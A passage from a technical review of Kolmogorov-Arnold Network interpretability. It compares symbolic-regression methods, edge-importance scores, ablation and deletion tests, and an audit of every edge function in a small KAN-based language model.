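The S2KAN paper's worked examples show how spread out a calculation can be even in a sparse network. In one power plant model, the temperature's path through a single hidden node accounted for only 0.92 of the 6.25 megawatts by which predicted output fell when the air warmed by 4 °C. In a concrete model, the most important hidden node accounted for 14.2 of the 24.7 megapascals of strength gained between day 3 and day 365. That node's formula contained sines and cosines, but the researchers point out that this doesn't mean strength rises and falls periodically. Over the range the model used, the node's contribution rose and levelled off. Bagrow and Bongard leave a broader question to future work: "when do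 interpretable components produce an interpretable model?"

### Fitting formulas one edge at a time

The usual way to turn a trained KAN into a formula is to fit each edge separately with the textbook function that matches it best. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this method is unreliable.

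Over a limited range, several stretched and shifted functions may fit a curve almost equally well. For instance, part of a sine wave can resemble a parabola. The choice between them may depend on the random start, the grid or where the fitting program begins its search. A function that fits one curve well can also make the network less accurate, because a small mismatch may fall where the next edge is steep and amplifies it. The program doesn't detect this because it fits one edge at a time.

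Their alternative tests each candidate function inside the network. It substitutes a candidate for the most important edge that is still a spline, briefly retrains the whole network and measures the error on held-out data. Then it restores the network and tries the next candidate. After trying them all, it keeps the best and moves to another edge. A faster variant uses gates to narrow down the candidates during training.

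Sovrano and colleagues compared these methods on ten physics formulas, varying the width of the hidden layer from 5 to 100 addition nodes, the strength of the complexity penalty and the number of pruning rounds. In-network selection had the lowest median test error on seven of the ten formulas. On those seven, its error was 63% to 99.8% lower than that of the standard edge-by-edge method, and the difference was statistically significant on six. On the other three, the best method also fitted each edge separately, but started from a KAN that used a different kind of bump instead of B-splines.

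The random start alone could make a large difference. On one formula, the standard method's test error averaged 1,310 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2,210. With in-network selection, the average was 0.74 and the standard deviation was 0.39.

The standard software can also favour simpler functions when it fits an edge, but Sovrano and colleagues turned this preference off for their comparison. The in-network method also used more computing time. More importantly, they mainly measured prediction error. They inspected the recovered formulas by eye but did not score whether different runs produced the same formula, which they suggest doing in future work. A stable error doesn't guarantee a stable explanation, since the two multiplication networks both have zero error on positive inputs.

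The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. With 25 candidate functions and 100 training steps for each, the slower method needs 2,500 steps per edge. Converting all 79,400 edges of the digit network this way would take almost 200 million steps.

### Is every correct decomposition an explanation?

Defenders of KANs can accept that decompositions aren't unique and still maintain that each one explains its own network. A network that multiplies by adding logarithms works that way even if another network multiplies differently. On this view, the curves describe the mechanism in the network and shouldn't be expected to describe the mechanism in the data. This is a good reply to questions about a particular model. The two multiplication networks agree on positive inputs but respond differently when an edge fails, and someone who knew only the overall function could not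 predict this.

The reply gives up much of what attracts scientists to KANs, though, because they usually hope the curves will reveal something about nature. If a different random initialization or a wider layer would have produced squares instead of logarithms, finding logarithms is little evidence about the process behind the data. A researcher would at least need to train many networks and check which parts of the decomposition recur, and even those may come from a bias in the training method.

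A decomposition can also be correct without being very useful. The ordinary KAN's two curves for sin(x)/x describe exactly how it computes its output, but a plot of that output against x is more helpful for understanding the network. In the example with two nodes sharing a logarithm, the ripples on both edges are real but don't affect the result. A complete set of plots shows such details alongside the ones that matter, and a reader can't tell them apart by looking at one edge.

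Training for recognisable curves avoids some of this, because people then use the readable network itself. In-network selection instead replaces the curves of an existing network and retrains it along the way, so the final formula describes a new model. It explains the old model only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Decompositions that fit the data about equally well can also make different predictions. Concrete normally gets stronger as it cures, but the ordinary KANs wrongly predicted that its strength would drop by more than one megapascal for a median of 63.5% of recipes. The median for S2KAN was 8.8%, although its test error was higher. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two methods also differed in how they measured and penalised error, so the menu of functions may not be the cause. The largest network in their experiments has 448 edges.

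## Testing whether the network uses what an edge plot shows

An edge plot shows the edge's output for each input in the plotted range, but not which of those inputs occur or what later layers do with the output. A reader who wants to use the plot as an explanation has to check its faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The usual check is to alter the edge and measure how the network's predictions change.

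### Two striking curves that do almost nothing

Suppose an edge's curve is zero up to x = 2 and then climbs to 10 at x = 3. A few extreme training examples may have stretched the grid that far, while ordinary inputs stay between −1 and 1. The climb dominates the plot, but the edge returns zero for every ordinary input, so deleting it wouldn't change the network's output on those inputs.

Another edge has the function 10 sin(πx), and its inputs cover the whole plotted range, from −1 to 1. It is the only edge into its hidden node, so the node's value ranges from −10 to 10. The edge from that node to the output is the line 0.001z, so the sine wave shifts the output by at most 0.01 in either direction. If the output normally varies by about 1, removing the wave would have no noticeable effect.

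*Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (Tavory and Feder, 2026) combines the two conditions in one quantity, exposure, calculated for each bump in an edge's spline. Let W be the slope of the network's output with respect to the edge's output. In ordinary regression, a bump's exposure is proportional to the average of W² over the data, with examples that miss the bump counted as zero. If exposure is zero, a tiny change in the bump's height can't affect the predictions. The formula doesn't include the height, so a tall bump can have no exposure and a nearly flat one can have a lot.

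A bump with zero exposure isn't always safe to delete. If no data reach the bump, deleting it is harmless. If data reach it but W is zero, deleting it may push the next node onto a part of its outgoing curve that isn't flat. For example, suppose an edge returns 10 for every input and the other edges into the same node add between 0 and 2. The outgoing curve is max(0, 5 − z), where z is the node's value. With the edge in place, z stays between 10 and 12, where the curve is flat at zero. Without it, z falls to between 0 and 2, and the outgoing edge returns between 3 and 5.

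### Four ways to score an edge

A reader with thousands of plots needs a score to decide which ones to look at. In the original KAN paper, Liu and colleagues used the average magnitude of the edge's output over N examples:

M = (1/N) · Σ |φ(x)|

Their software keeps a hidden node only if at least one incoming and one outgoing edge score above 0.01. The unreached climb correctly scores zero, but the wave scores 6.4 because M contains no information about later layers.

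*KAN 2.0* replaces this with a score that works backwards from the output. Each output node starts with a score A of 1. The edge from node i to node j then receives

Bᵢⱼ = Aⱼ · sd(edge) / sd(node j)

where sd is the standard deviation over the data, and node i's own score Aᵢ is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If the rest of the output has a standard deviation of 1, the wave now scores only 0.007. Dividing by the node's standard deviation also removes the arbitrary scale of hidden nodes. In a network trained on (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, output magnitude made x₃ and x₄ look more important than x₁ and x₂. The new score treated all four alike.

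However, an edge can get a high score for moving a node even if the next curve doesn't respond to that movement. Suppose the only outgoing edge of the two-digit node z = a + 10b computes z mod 10. The result is a, so b has no effect on it. But the edge from b scores 0.995 and the edge from a scores 0.0995, because b moves the node ten times as far.

A gradient-weighted score multiplies the edge's output by the slope of the prediction ŷ with respect to that output:

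I = average of |φ · ∂ŷ/∂φ|

This estimates how far the prediction would move if the edge's output dropped to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same on the way down. The assumption fails for the edge that always returns 10. (Names are not a reliable guide to formulas here. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) uses a "backward attribution metric" that it defines as the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the edge function.)

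The range of a curve is simpler still:

R = max φ − min φ

The calculation takes the maximum and minimum over the edge's grid, so it uses no data. It therefore can't detect either problem in the opening examples.

| Edge | Magnitude M | *KAN 2.0* score B | Gradient-weighted I | Range R | Change in output if the edge returns zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb that no data reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
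| Wave followed by a nearly flat edge | 6.4 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 20 | at most 0.01 |
| Constant 10 that holds the next curve flat | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 to 5 |
| Tens digit, when the output uses only the units | 45 | 0.995 | 45 | 90 | 0 |

Each score is badly wrong about at least two of these edges. The edges are extreme cases, so the table shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Scores computed from data also depend on which data is used. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*, trained KANs of shape [2,5,1] to multiply two numbers between −1 and 1, then scored the hidden nodes by magnitude. The second node scored highest on the full range, but the first scored highest when they used only inputs between −1 and 0. Pruning with the scores from the narrower range left a network whose formula was roughly −0.01x₂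 + 0.01eˣ¹ plus a constant, which doesn't multiply the two inputs.

Their alternative uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a node over all possible groups of the other nodes. These values ranked the second node first on every range, and pruning with them recovered x₁x₂ plus a small constant. But Fan and colleagues define a group's effect by the network's average output. A node that raises half the predictions and lowers the other half by the same amount could therefore score zero, even if it changes individual predictions a lot.

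### Edges in a forecasting network

Mysore tested edge scores by removing edges from KANs that forecast time series, such as weather measurements. *Temporal Functional Circuits* (Mysore, 2026) starts from the position that "visualizing learned splines is not the same as explaining forecasts". The forecasting model adds KAN corrections to a linear forecast:

forecast = linear(x) + g₁ · KAN₁(x) + g₂ · KAN₂(x)

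KAN₁ handles the smoothed trend in the data and KAN₂ handles what remains after subtracting the trend. For each variable, a small MLP calculates the gates g₁ and g₂, which are numbers between 0 and 1. Training penalises open gates, which favours using the KANs only where they reduce the error.

The gates responded to the data roughly as intended. With the penalty on, they closed completely for a plain sine wave. Without the penalty, the gated model's error was 59% lower than a linear model's on an artificial signal that alternated between two patterns. On real weather data, the KAN corrections were on average 38% as large as the forecast, and removing them raised the error by 6.9%. On one set of electricity-transformer data, the corrections were only 0.4% as large as the forecast, so understanding the edges there would explain almost nothing about the forecasts.

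Replacing the KANs with MLPs made little difference to accuracy. On the weather data, the mean squared error was 0.149 with KANs and 0.150 with MLPs. The gated KAN had the best or joint best result on four of eight datasets, but many of the differences were within one standard deviation. Mysore concludes that the KAN's advantage is interpretability, which makes the tests on its edges more important.

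The paper describes each edge in four parts:

- its learned curve;
- the input time steps it responds to;
- its importance, measured by the gradient-weighted score;
- the effect of an intervention, measured by the rise in forecast error after someone changes the edge.

To find the time steps, Mysore measures how much the quantity inside the gradient-weighted score, φ · ∂ŷ/∂φ, changes when each past measurement changes slightly. The architecture also helps, because each first-layer edge belongs to one patch of time steps. For the weather data, the network cuts the past 336 time steps into 41 overlapping patches of 16 and turns each patch into 32 numbers, and every first-layer edge starts at one of these numbers.

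Mysore checked the method on an artificial signal in which each value depended on the values 3 and 12 steps earlier. The method identified those steps with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.44, compared with 0.07 for random guesses and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients, a standard method that treats the model as a whole. The check pooled all the edges, so it doesn't establish that the time steps assigned to any single edge are correct.

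Mysore acknowledges that the attribution is most direct for first-layer edges, because a deeper edge receives a mixture of all the patches. Mysore also warns that people can inspect an edge function without finding any human meaning in it. Even in the first layer, the horizontal axis is a learned mixture of 16 measurements, not something like temperature or pressure.

### Zeroing, averaging and removing the spline

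Mysore defines three interventions on an edge. An experimenter can set the edge's output to zero, replace that output with its average over the data, or remove the spline and keep the SiLU term.

Zeroing an edge's output and replacing it with its average can give opposite answers about whether the network uses it. Averaging changes nothing for the edge that always returns 10, but zeroing that edge changes the next edge's output by 3 to 5. For the tens digit b, zeroing 10b changes nothing, but replacing it with its average of 45 gives (a + 45) mod 10, which is always 5 away from a. Replacing 10b with its value from another example would correctly show that b doesn't matter.

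The same disagreement occurs in trained networks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 MLP neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the values barely differed between questions. The preference depended on the neurons being active, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information specific to a question. Mysore reports results for zeroing and spline removal but not for averaging, so some of Mysore's zeroing effects may also come from removing a constant.

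Removing an edge's spline, which is possible only in a KAN, tests whether the learned shape matters beyond the fixed SiLU curve. Mysore did this to the 20 edges with the largest range in the part of the weather model that handles the residual. The error rose by 0.000038, compared with 0.000091 when the same edges were set to zero, so removing the splines had 41% of the effect of zeroing the edges. The learned shapes do affect the forecasts, but they don't account for everything these edges contribute. On one set of transformer data, removing the splines had only 6% of the effect of zeroing, though even zeroing had almost no effect there.

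### Deletion curves

A deletion curve tests a whole ranking. The experimenter removes more and more edges from the top of the list and plots the rise in error, then repeats this with random edges and with edges from the bottom. If the ranking is faithful, removing the top edges should do the most damage and removing the bottom ones the least. (*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* includes a similar test that ranks edges by activity.)

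Ranking edges by range passed this test on the weather data. Zeroing the top 50 edges raised the error by 0.00022, while zeroing 50 random edges had no measurable effect in 50 draws. When Mysore replaced all the KAN weights with random ones, the effect of zeroing the top 50 disappeared. Across three training runs, the result was statistically significant on the weather dataset, the solar-power dataset and one of the transformer datasets, but not on a heart-rate dataset.

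The effects are very small, though. An increase of 0.00022 is 0.15% of the weather model's error. Mysore also removed only the top-ranked edges, and the table shows how much of the damage from removing all the KAN layers this reproduced.

| Edges removed | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 2.1% | 13.1% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Solar power | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 7.8% |

In the architecture for the weather data, each KAN has 41 × 32 × 64 = 83,968 first-layer edges, so 5,000 edges are about 6% of one KAN's first layer. Some edges matter much more than others, but a person could study the plots of the 5,000 most important edges and still miss most of the correction. Part of the shortfall may come from the trend KAN, because Mysore's main deletion tests remove edges only from the residual KAN.

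The top three plots for the weather data show an S-shaped curve, an oscillating curve and a curve with a kink, all from edges that read the most recent patch. Zeroing the S-shaped edge or the kinked one raised the error by less than 0.01%, and zeroing the oscillating one lowered it very slightly. So the ranking works for groups of edges, but its most striking curves explain almost nothing by themselves.

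### Why the rankings disagree

On the weather data, removing the 50 edges with the largest range did 20 times as much damage as removing the 50 edges with the highest gradient-weighted scores. This is surprising, because only the gradient-weighted score accounts for real inputs and later layers. Mysore concludes that range is itself a strong sign of importance.

However, the comparison was uneven because Mysore calculated gradient-weighted scores for only 200 edges chosen in advance, and the three edges with the largest range were not among them. The result may therefore reflect how Mysore chose the 200 edges as much as any weakness in the score. The advantage was also far smaller in absolute terms on one set of transformer data and indistinguishable from noise on another.

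There are also real reasons for the scores to differ. The gradient is a poor guide to large changes, as the edge that always returns 10 shows. Mysore also adds the slopes for all future time steps before taking the absolute value. If an edge raises the early part of a forecast and lowers the later part, the slopes can cancel and leave a score near zero, even though both changes affect the error.

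Range may also be a better indicator of use than its formula suggests. Splines start near zero, and the prediction error can change a bump's height only when data reach the bump and later layers pass on its effect. A spline with a wide range therefore probably affected the predictions at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end. This would explain why range often indicates use but can be badly wrong for particular edges.

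Because the scores disagree, a diagram of "the most important edges" depends heavily on which score was used. Two readers of the same network could choose different scores and study entirely different curves. Anyone who publishes such a diagram should name the score and report the effect of removing those edges together, not only the effect of removing edges ranked near them.

### Edges that matter only in combination

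As with neurons, removing edges one at a time can miss duplicates, and wide layers make such duplication easy. Suppose two edges into a node each return 1 when a feature is present, and the outgoing curve is min(z, 1), where z is the sum of the node's inputs. When the feature is present, removing either edge leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this is a systematic flaw in experiments that test what would happen without one particular component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes such a pair as an OR gate and concludes that methods based on disrupting components can't fully recover it.

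The outgoing curve max(0, z − 1) turns the same pair of edges into an AND gate. The output is 1 with both edges and 0 if either is removed, so each edge appears to account for the entire output. Adding the two effects counts that output twice.

Removing a single edge can also exaggerate its importance. If two edges into a node always return 5 and −5, removing one shifts the node by 5, although the pair contributes nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a stricter test to guard against hidden cancellation. On a given input, removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant components should leave the model's output unchanged.

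Even networks built for readability show evidence of redundancy. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model that replaces the usual feed-forward neurons with readable logical units. Disabling a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words changed the predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

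An experimenter can test every subset of a small group. Yavuz did so with groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, on questions that take two steps of reasoning. One question asked for the villain of a film without naming the film's hero directly. Changing the 12 neurons could make the model answer "Simba", the intermediate name, instead of "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where changing the whole group shifted the model's preference this way, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the shift alone, so neither was the only mechanism.

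This approach can't cover a whole KAN. The 83,968 first-layer edges in one part of the weather model form about 3.5 billion pairs, and larger groups would add many more combinations. A more practical option is the test Arora and colleagues used on neurons, which keeps a proposed set and replaces everything else at once. If the behaviour doesn't change, the set is sufficient under that replacement, though another set may be sufficient too. Mysore's tables include deletions of at most 50 bottom-ranked edges, so we can't tell from them how many of the remaining edges could be removed without harming the forecasts.

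## Reading every edge of a small language model

In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente reconstructed all 884,736 feed-forward edge functions in a small language model and measured the shape of each one. Most studies of large KANs plot only a handful of edges.

### A chatbot with the personality of a fish

The model is a transformer with six layers and activation vectors of 384 coordinates. In each layer, a KAN replaces the usual feed-forward block and connects every input coordinate to every output coordinate, which gives 384 × 384 = 147,456 edges. With a grid size of 2, each edge's curve is a mixture of six functions: five bumps and the SiLU. The curves hold about 5.3 million of the model's 9.83 million parameters. Most of the other parameters belong to attention and to the vectors that represent words, which have no edge functions to plot.

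Alves and Vicente trained the model on GuppyLM, a set of 60,000 short exchanges in which a chatbot answers in the character of a fish. Its vocabulary has only 2,393 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because this material is so narrow, they repeated the audit on models trained on BabyLM Strict-Small, which has about 10 million words, including speech addressed to children, and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

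Each feed-forward block here has only one KAN layer, so it is an additive model of its input vector. Interactions between coordinates must arise elsewhere, such as in attention or when one layer feeds the next.

### Three ways to measure a curve

To summarise the curves, Alves and Vicente evaluated each one at 200 points across its grid, plus a 5% margin. They then calculated a nonlinearity score:

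NLS(f) = ‖f − f_affine‖ / (‖f‖ + ε)

Here f_affine is the straight line closest to the curve, the double bars denote size over the sampled points, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A straight line scores 0, and the parabola x² between −1 and 1 scores 0.67. Edges that score above 0.1 count as nonlinear. The denominator includes the curve's overall height, so the same bend scores lower on a curve that sits far from zero.

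Functional principal component analysis looks for shapes that a layer's curves have in common. It finds the shape that accounts for the most variation around the average curve, then the shape that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. If four of these shapes, called components, explain 99% of the variance, adding the right amount of each to the average closely reproduces nearly every curve.

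The closed-form test checks whether an edge's curve matches a short formula. Alves and Vicente ran it on the 50 most active edges in each layer, which comes to 300 edges, or about one in 3,000. They measured activity with a score computed from the curve alone and counted edges that scored 0.01 or less as inactive. For each edge tested, they tried six formulas: linear, quadratic, cubic, sigmoid, tanh and x · SiLU(x). They counted a match if R² exceeded 0.99.

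### What an untrained network scores

The table compares the trained models with a network that still has its random starting values.

| Grid size 2 | GuppyLM, trained | BabyLM, trained | BabyLM, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity score | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Nonlinear edges | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive edges | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variance in four components | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
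| Closed-form matches among the most active edges | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

In the GuppyLM model, about 777,000 edges are nonlinear and about 3,500 are inactive. These figures are stable across training runs, but they are almost the same in the untrained network. This is partly because the SiLU alone scores 0.23 between −1 and 1, so an edge can pass the threshold before any training. The percentage of edges counted as nonlinear also depends on the threshold. In a repeat with three training runs, 97.3% of edges scored above 0.05 and 66.8% above 0.20.

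The four components explain 99.9% of the variance because the grid is coarse. If every curve is a mixture of six functions, six components are enough to reproduce all of them, whatever the weights are. Alves and Vicente varied the size of the random starting values a hundredfold and still got 99.9%, so they don't count that figure as evidence of learning. A high percentage would not make a network understandable either, since a single component explains 100% of the variance for the straight-line weights of an MLP.

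The share of closed-form matches increases with training, from about 64% to 93%. Alves and Vicente conclude that training makes the most active curves smoother. They don't claim to have found symbolic laws, since low-degree polynomials often fit smooth curves over a limited range. The most common match was a cubic. This is especially likely with a grid size of 2, because each spline then consists of two cubic pieces that meet at one point and has only one more degree of freedom than a single cubic.

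The results from the two corpora are nearly identical, which Alves and Vicente take as evidence that the edge statistics aren't peculiar to GuppyLM. But a model that talks like a fish and one trained on children's language must have learned different things, so statistics that hardly differ between them can't describe what either one learned.

### The same measurement on an MLP

An MLP has no single connection from an input coordinate to an output coordinate of its feed-forward block, because every signal passes through hidden neurons. Alves and Vicente therefore probed the MLP by varying one input coordinate, holding the others at zero and recording one output coordinate. The median nonlinearity score, which measures how strongly a curve bends, was 0.268 for these probes and 0.281 for the KAN's edges, so it doesn't distinguish the two networks.

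A KAN edge has the same curve whatever the values of the other inputs, whereas a curve probed from the MLP describes only one setting of them. Suppose a hidden neuron in the MLP computes GELU(x₁ + x₂), where GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. With x₂ at 0, as in the probe, the neuron's response to x₁ bends around zero. With x₂ at 5, the response is practically a straight line over the same range. In real text, the other inputs are rarely all zero.

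### Finer grids, rougher curves

Alves and Vicente trained the same network with finer grids and repeated the audit to find out how much the tidy results depended on the coarse grid. At the larger grid sizes, they trained for up to 16,000 steps instead of 8,000. Validation loss is the prediction error on text held back from training, measured in nats, and lower is better.

| Grid size | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
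|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions mixed in each edge | 6 | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Variance in four components, trained | 99.9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| Variance in four components, untrained | 99.9% | 91% | 65% | not given |
| Closed-form matches | 97% | 18.7% | 13.3% | 1% |
| Validation loss | 0.288 | 0.312 | 0.371 | 3.02 |

The share of the most active curves that matched one of the six formulas fell from 97% (slightly higher than in the main audit) to less than 20% when the grid size was raised from 2 to 5. The architecture and training text were the same, but each spline at grid size 5 had eight bumps, and a single cubic accounts for only four of its eight degrees of freedom. With the extra freedom, training produced rougher curves.

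The share of variance captured by four components fell more gradually, and much of that fall also comes from the grid. At a grid size of 5, the share is 91% in both trained and untrained networks. At 10, it is ten points higher in the trained network, which is the only sign in these figures that training draws the curves towards a few common shapes.

Alves and Vicente call the loss at the first three grid sizes comparable and attribute the change to the grid rather than to poor training. But the loss rises by 0.083 nats between grid sizes 2 and 10, much more than the typical spread of about 0.011 they report between the architectures they tested on this corpus. Some of the roughness at grid size 10 may therefore come from poorer training. Poorer training is less likely to explain the change from 2 to 5, where the loss rises by only 0.024 but the closed-form matches fall sharply. The network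 with grid size 20 never trained properly, so its curves are weak evidence of what a good network would learn.

In defence of KANs, the network with the smoothest curves was also the most accurate of the four, so choosing it did not mean giving up accuracy. The smoothest network may not be the most accurate on tasks that need intricate edge functions.

### Removing the quietest edges

Alves and Vicente also tested the audit's ranking of edges. They set the least active edges to zero, measured the increase in validation loss, and did the same with randomly chosen edges. For comparison, they removed hidden neurons from the feed-forward blocks of an MLP, choosing them by how active they were on data, by the size of their weights, or at random.

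| Increase in loss (nats) after removing | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, least active edges | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.073 |
| KAN, random edges | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.198 | 0.591 | 1.591 |
| MLP, least active neurons | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| MLP, smallest weights | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.538 | 1.983 |
| MLP, random neurons | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.236 |

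The activity ranking is a good guide to which edges the KAN can do without. Removing the least active 30% of edges did less damage than removing a random 10%. Like a curve's range, activity doesn't reflect which inputs occur or what later layers do, but it worked well for choosing large groups of edges to remove.

Alves and Vicente report that removing 30% of the KAN's edges raises the loss by 0.008 nats, while removing 30% of the MLP's neurons raises it by 0.011 with the best method. In their detailed results, however, 0.011 is the figure for removing neurons at random, and removing the least active neurons raises the loss by 0.013. Either way, the MLP tolerates pruning nearly as well as the KAN, and Alves and Vicente accordingly say that graceful pruning isn't unique to KANs. The comparison may slightly favour the KAN, because removing individual edges allows a finer choice than removing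 whole neurons.

The KAN's score does have a practical advantage, since it is computed from the curves alone, without running any text through the model. But pruning a quarter of the edges still leaves 663,552, which is far too many to read.

### Sixty-one weeks of plots

At ten seconds a plot, viewing all 884,736 edges once would take about 2,458 hours, or 61 weeks at 40 hours a week. With a quarter of the edges removed, it would still take 1,843 hours. Neither figure includes time to compare curves or to work out what happens when the model adds 384 of them together.

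The audit's statistics summarise the curves so that nobody has to view them all, but they don't explain what any particular curve does in the model. Suppose they show that an edge from coordinate 17 to coordinate 212 is mostly a smooth rise with a slight bump. A reader still doesn't know what either coordinate represents, which sentences change the value of the first, or how later layers use the second. The paper doesn't identify any features or explain any behaviour, such as how the chatbot comes to mention water. It also doesn't identify a circuit, which Barez and colleagues define as a graph of interacting components that describes how a model carries out a behaviour. Alves and Vicente acknowledge that "causal circuit claims would require separate interventions".

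A high rate of matches to simple formulas doesn't show that people can read a network. *Neural Network Solvers for Nonlinear ODEs* (2026) fits formulas to KANs with five nodes per hidden layer, trained on five differential equations. Depending on the equation, between 65% and 95% of edges matched with R² above 0.99, and most of the others were nearly constant. The candidate formulas and the choice of edges differ from those in the language-model audit, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a person can follow a few dozen well-matched curves from input to output, but not hundreds of thousands.

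Liu and his co-authors acknowledge in *KAN 2.0* that as a KAN grows, the combined output of its curves becomes increasingly difficult to manage, even if each curve is interpretable. They conclude that a KAN may remain interpretable only at a relatively small scale, unless other tools supplement the plots.

### Exact, separable and editable

Alves and Vicente make a narrower case for KANs, as tools for studying what the feed-forward layers of language models compute. They argue that a KAN edge function, unlike an MLP probe, is a real part of the computation, and that an experimenter can remove or change it without affecting any other edge function.

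Within one feed-forward block, this is a considerable advantage. Suppose the curve from coordinate 17 to coordinate 212 rises by 0.3 as its input goes from 0 to 1. Because the block is additive, that change adds 0.3 to the block's output at coordinate 212 in every sentence. Flattening the curve removes exactly that contribution and leaves the block's other 383 outputs unchanged. In an MLP, by contrast, changing one of a neuron's incoming weights can alter every output of the block, by amounts that depend on the neuron's other inputs.

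The guarantee holds only within the block, because attention and later layers can amplify the 0.3, cancel it or be unaffected by it, depending on the sentence. The edits in the paper were also crude, since Alves and Vicente only set edges to zero and measured the overall loss. A stronger demonstration would redraw a few chosen curves and change one behaviour in a predicted way, without disturbing others. Other researchers could attempt this, because ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026) offers the trained models for download.

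### The accurate variants have no separate edge curves

The audited KAN design performed worse than an MLP. On GuppyLM, its average validation loss was 0.288, compared with 0.277 for an MLP with GELU, and it took about twice as long to generate text. The KAN was smaller than the MLP, which had 11.62 million parameters, and this may explain part of the gap. After training on BabyLM, the KAN scored about 59% and the MLP about 63% on BLiMP, a grammar test that checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair. Guessing would score 50%.

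Two other designs from the KAN family, one based on Chebyshev polynomials and one on ratios of polynomials, matched the MLP on this test. But both keep the MLP's two large weight matrices and replace only its activation function, using learned curves that whole groups of nodes share. An edge-by-edge audit wouldn't apply to them because they have no separate curve on each connection. None of the models with readable edges that Alves and Vicente tested matched the MLP.

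Alves and Vicente also trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using MLPEdge, which puts a tiny one-variable MLP on each edge instead of a spline. It reached a perplexity of 20.96, compared with 16.58 for an ordinary MLP transformer (lower is better). Each model was trained only once, so better results with other settings remain possible. They did not extend the edge audit to this size. At GPT-2's width of 768, each layer has 589,824 edges, four times as many as in the audited model.

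### Larger KANs in other fields

No comparable audit of a large vision KAN appears to have been published, and researchers in other fields have usually turned to something simpler than reading every edge. *KAN we improve on HEP classification tasks?* (2024), a particle physics study, describes the diagram of its [22,45,1] network, which has 1,035 edges, as complex and difficult for humans to interpret. The study uses shallow networks for interpretation instead, including one with a single layer.

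*DecompKAN* (2026) plots only the eight widest-ranging edges from the first KAN layer of each branch of a forecasting network. Most of these curves oscillate when the data are weather measurements, but look like thresholds when the data come from body sensors. The two trained networks therefore differ in the shapes of their plotted edges, whereas the language-model statistics showed no such difference between corpora. However, the curves act on learned mixtures of the measurements, so connecting them to particular sensors requires further analysis.

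In *KAN You See It?*, Rege Cambrin, Poeta and colleagues (2024) used a network with KAN layers to find crop fields in satellite images. They found that about 26% of the learned functions in one layer had a variance below 1, and 8% had a variance below 0.1. They took this as a sign that parts of the layer were irrelevant, but a small variance is weak evidence of that when a node's scale is arbitrary. Their main finding about the network, that it concentrates on field boundaries, came from Grad-CAM, a standard method that highlights influential parts of an image and also works on ordinary networks.

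Limited computing power also restricts what researchers can measure. *Predicting Functions, Not Features* (2026) trains a KAN to outline structures in medical images and uses the outputs of individual edges as training targets. In large layers, calculating every edge's output for every part of every image would take too much computation, so the method samples edges. The language-model audit avoided this computation by drawing each curve once without any data, so it has no record of how the model uses its edges on actual sentences.

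In *KANEx*, Shailya, Ravi and colleagues (2026) added small KANs to the end of existing image networks that classify chest X-rays. To explain a diagnosis, they pass the features from each region of the X-ray through the whole KAN and colour the region by the resulting score, without examining individual edge functions. With a vision transformer, these heatmaps overlapped slightly better with boxes marked on the X-rays than those from the best standard method on the original network (0.079 compared with 0.067, where 1 is a perfect match). But the same procedure would work with an MLP in place of the KAN, and they don't report testing one, so the improvement may come from how they made the heatmaps rather than from the splines.

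## Making the network small enough to read

Liu and colleagues start with a KAN that is larger than it needs to be and cut it down until a person can follow the remaining graph. They intend only this smaller network to be read edge by edge. Composition and shared nodes cause much less trouble when ten edges are left, so the dispute is then about how often a network can shrink that far and stay accurate.

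### From fifteen edges to a formula

The main worked example is the function exp(sin(πx) + y²). A KAN of shape [2,1,1] can compute it exactly, but the user in the example doesn't know that and starts with shape [2,5,1].

Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the edges. The magnitude |φ| of an edge is its average absolute output over the training examples, and each layer Φ contributes two terms:

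|Φ| = Σ |φ|

S(Φ) = −Σ p_φ log p_φ, where p_φ = |φ| / |Φ|

total loss = prediction error + α · Σ over layers (|Φ| + S(Φ))

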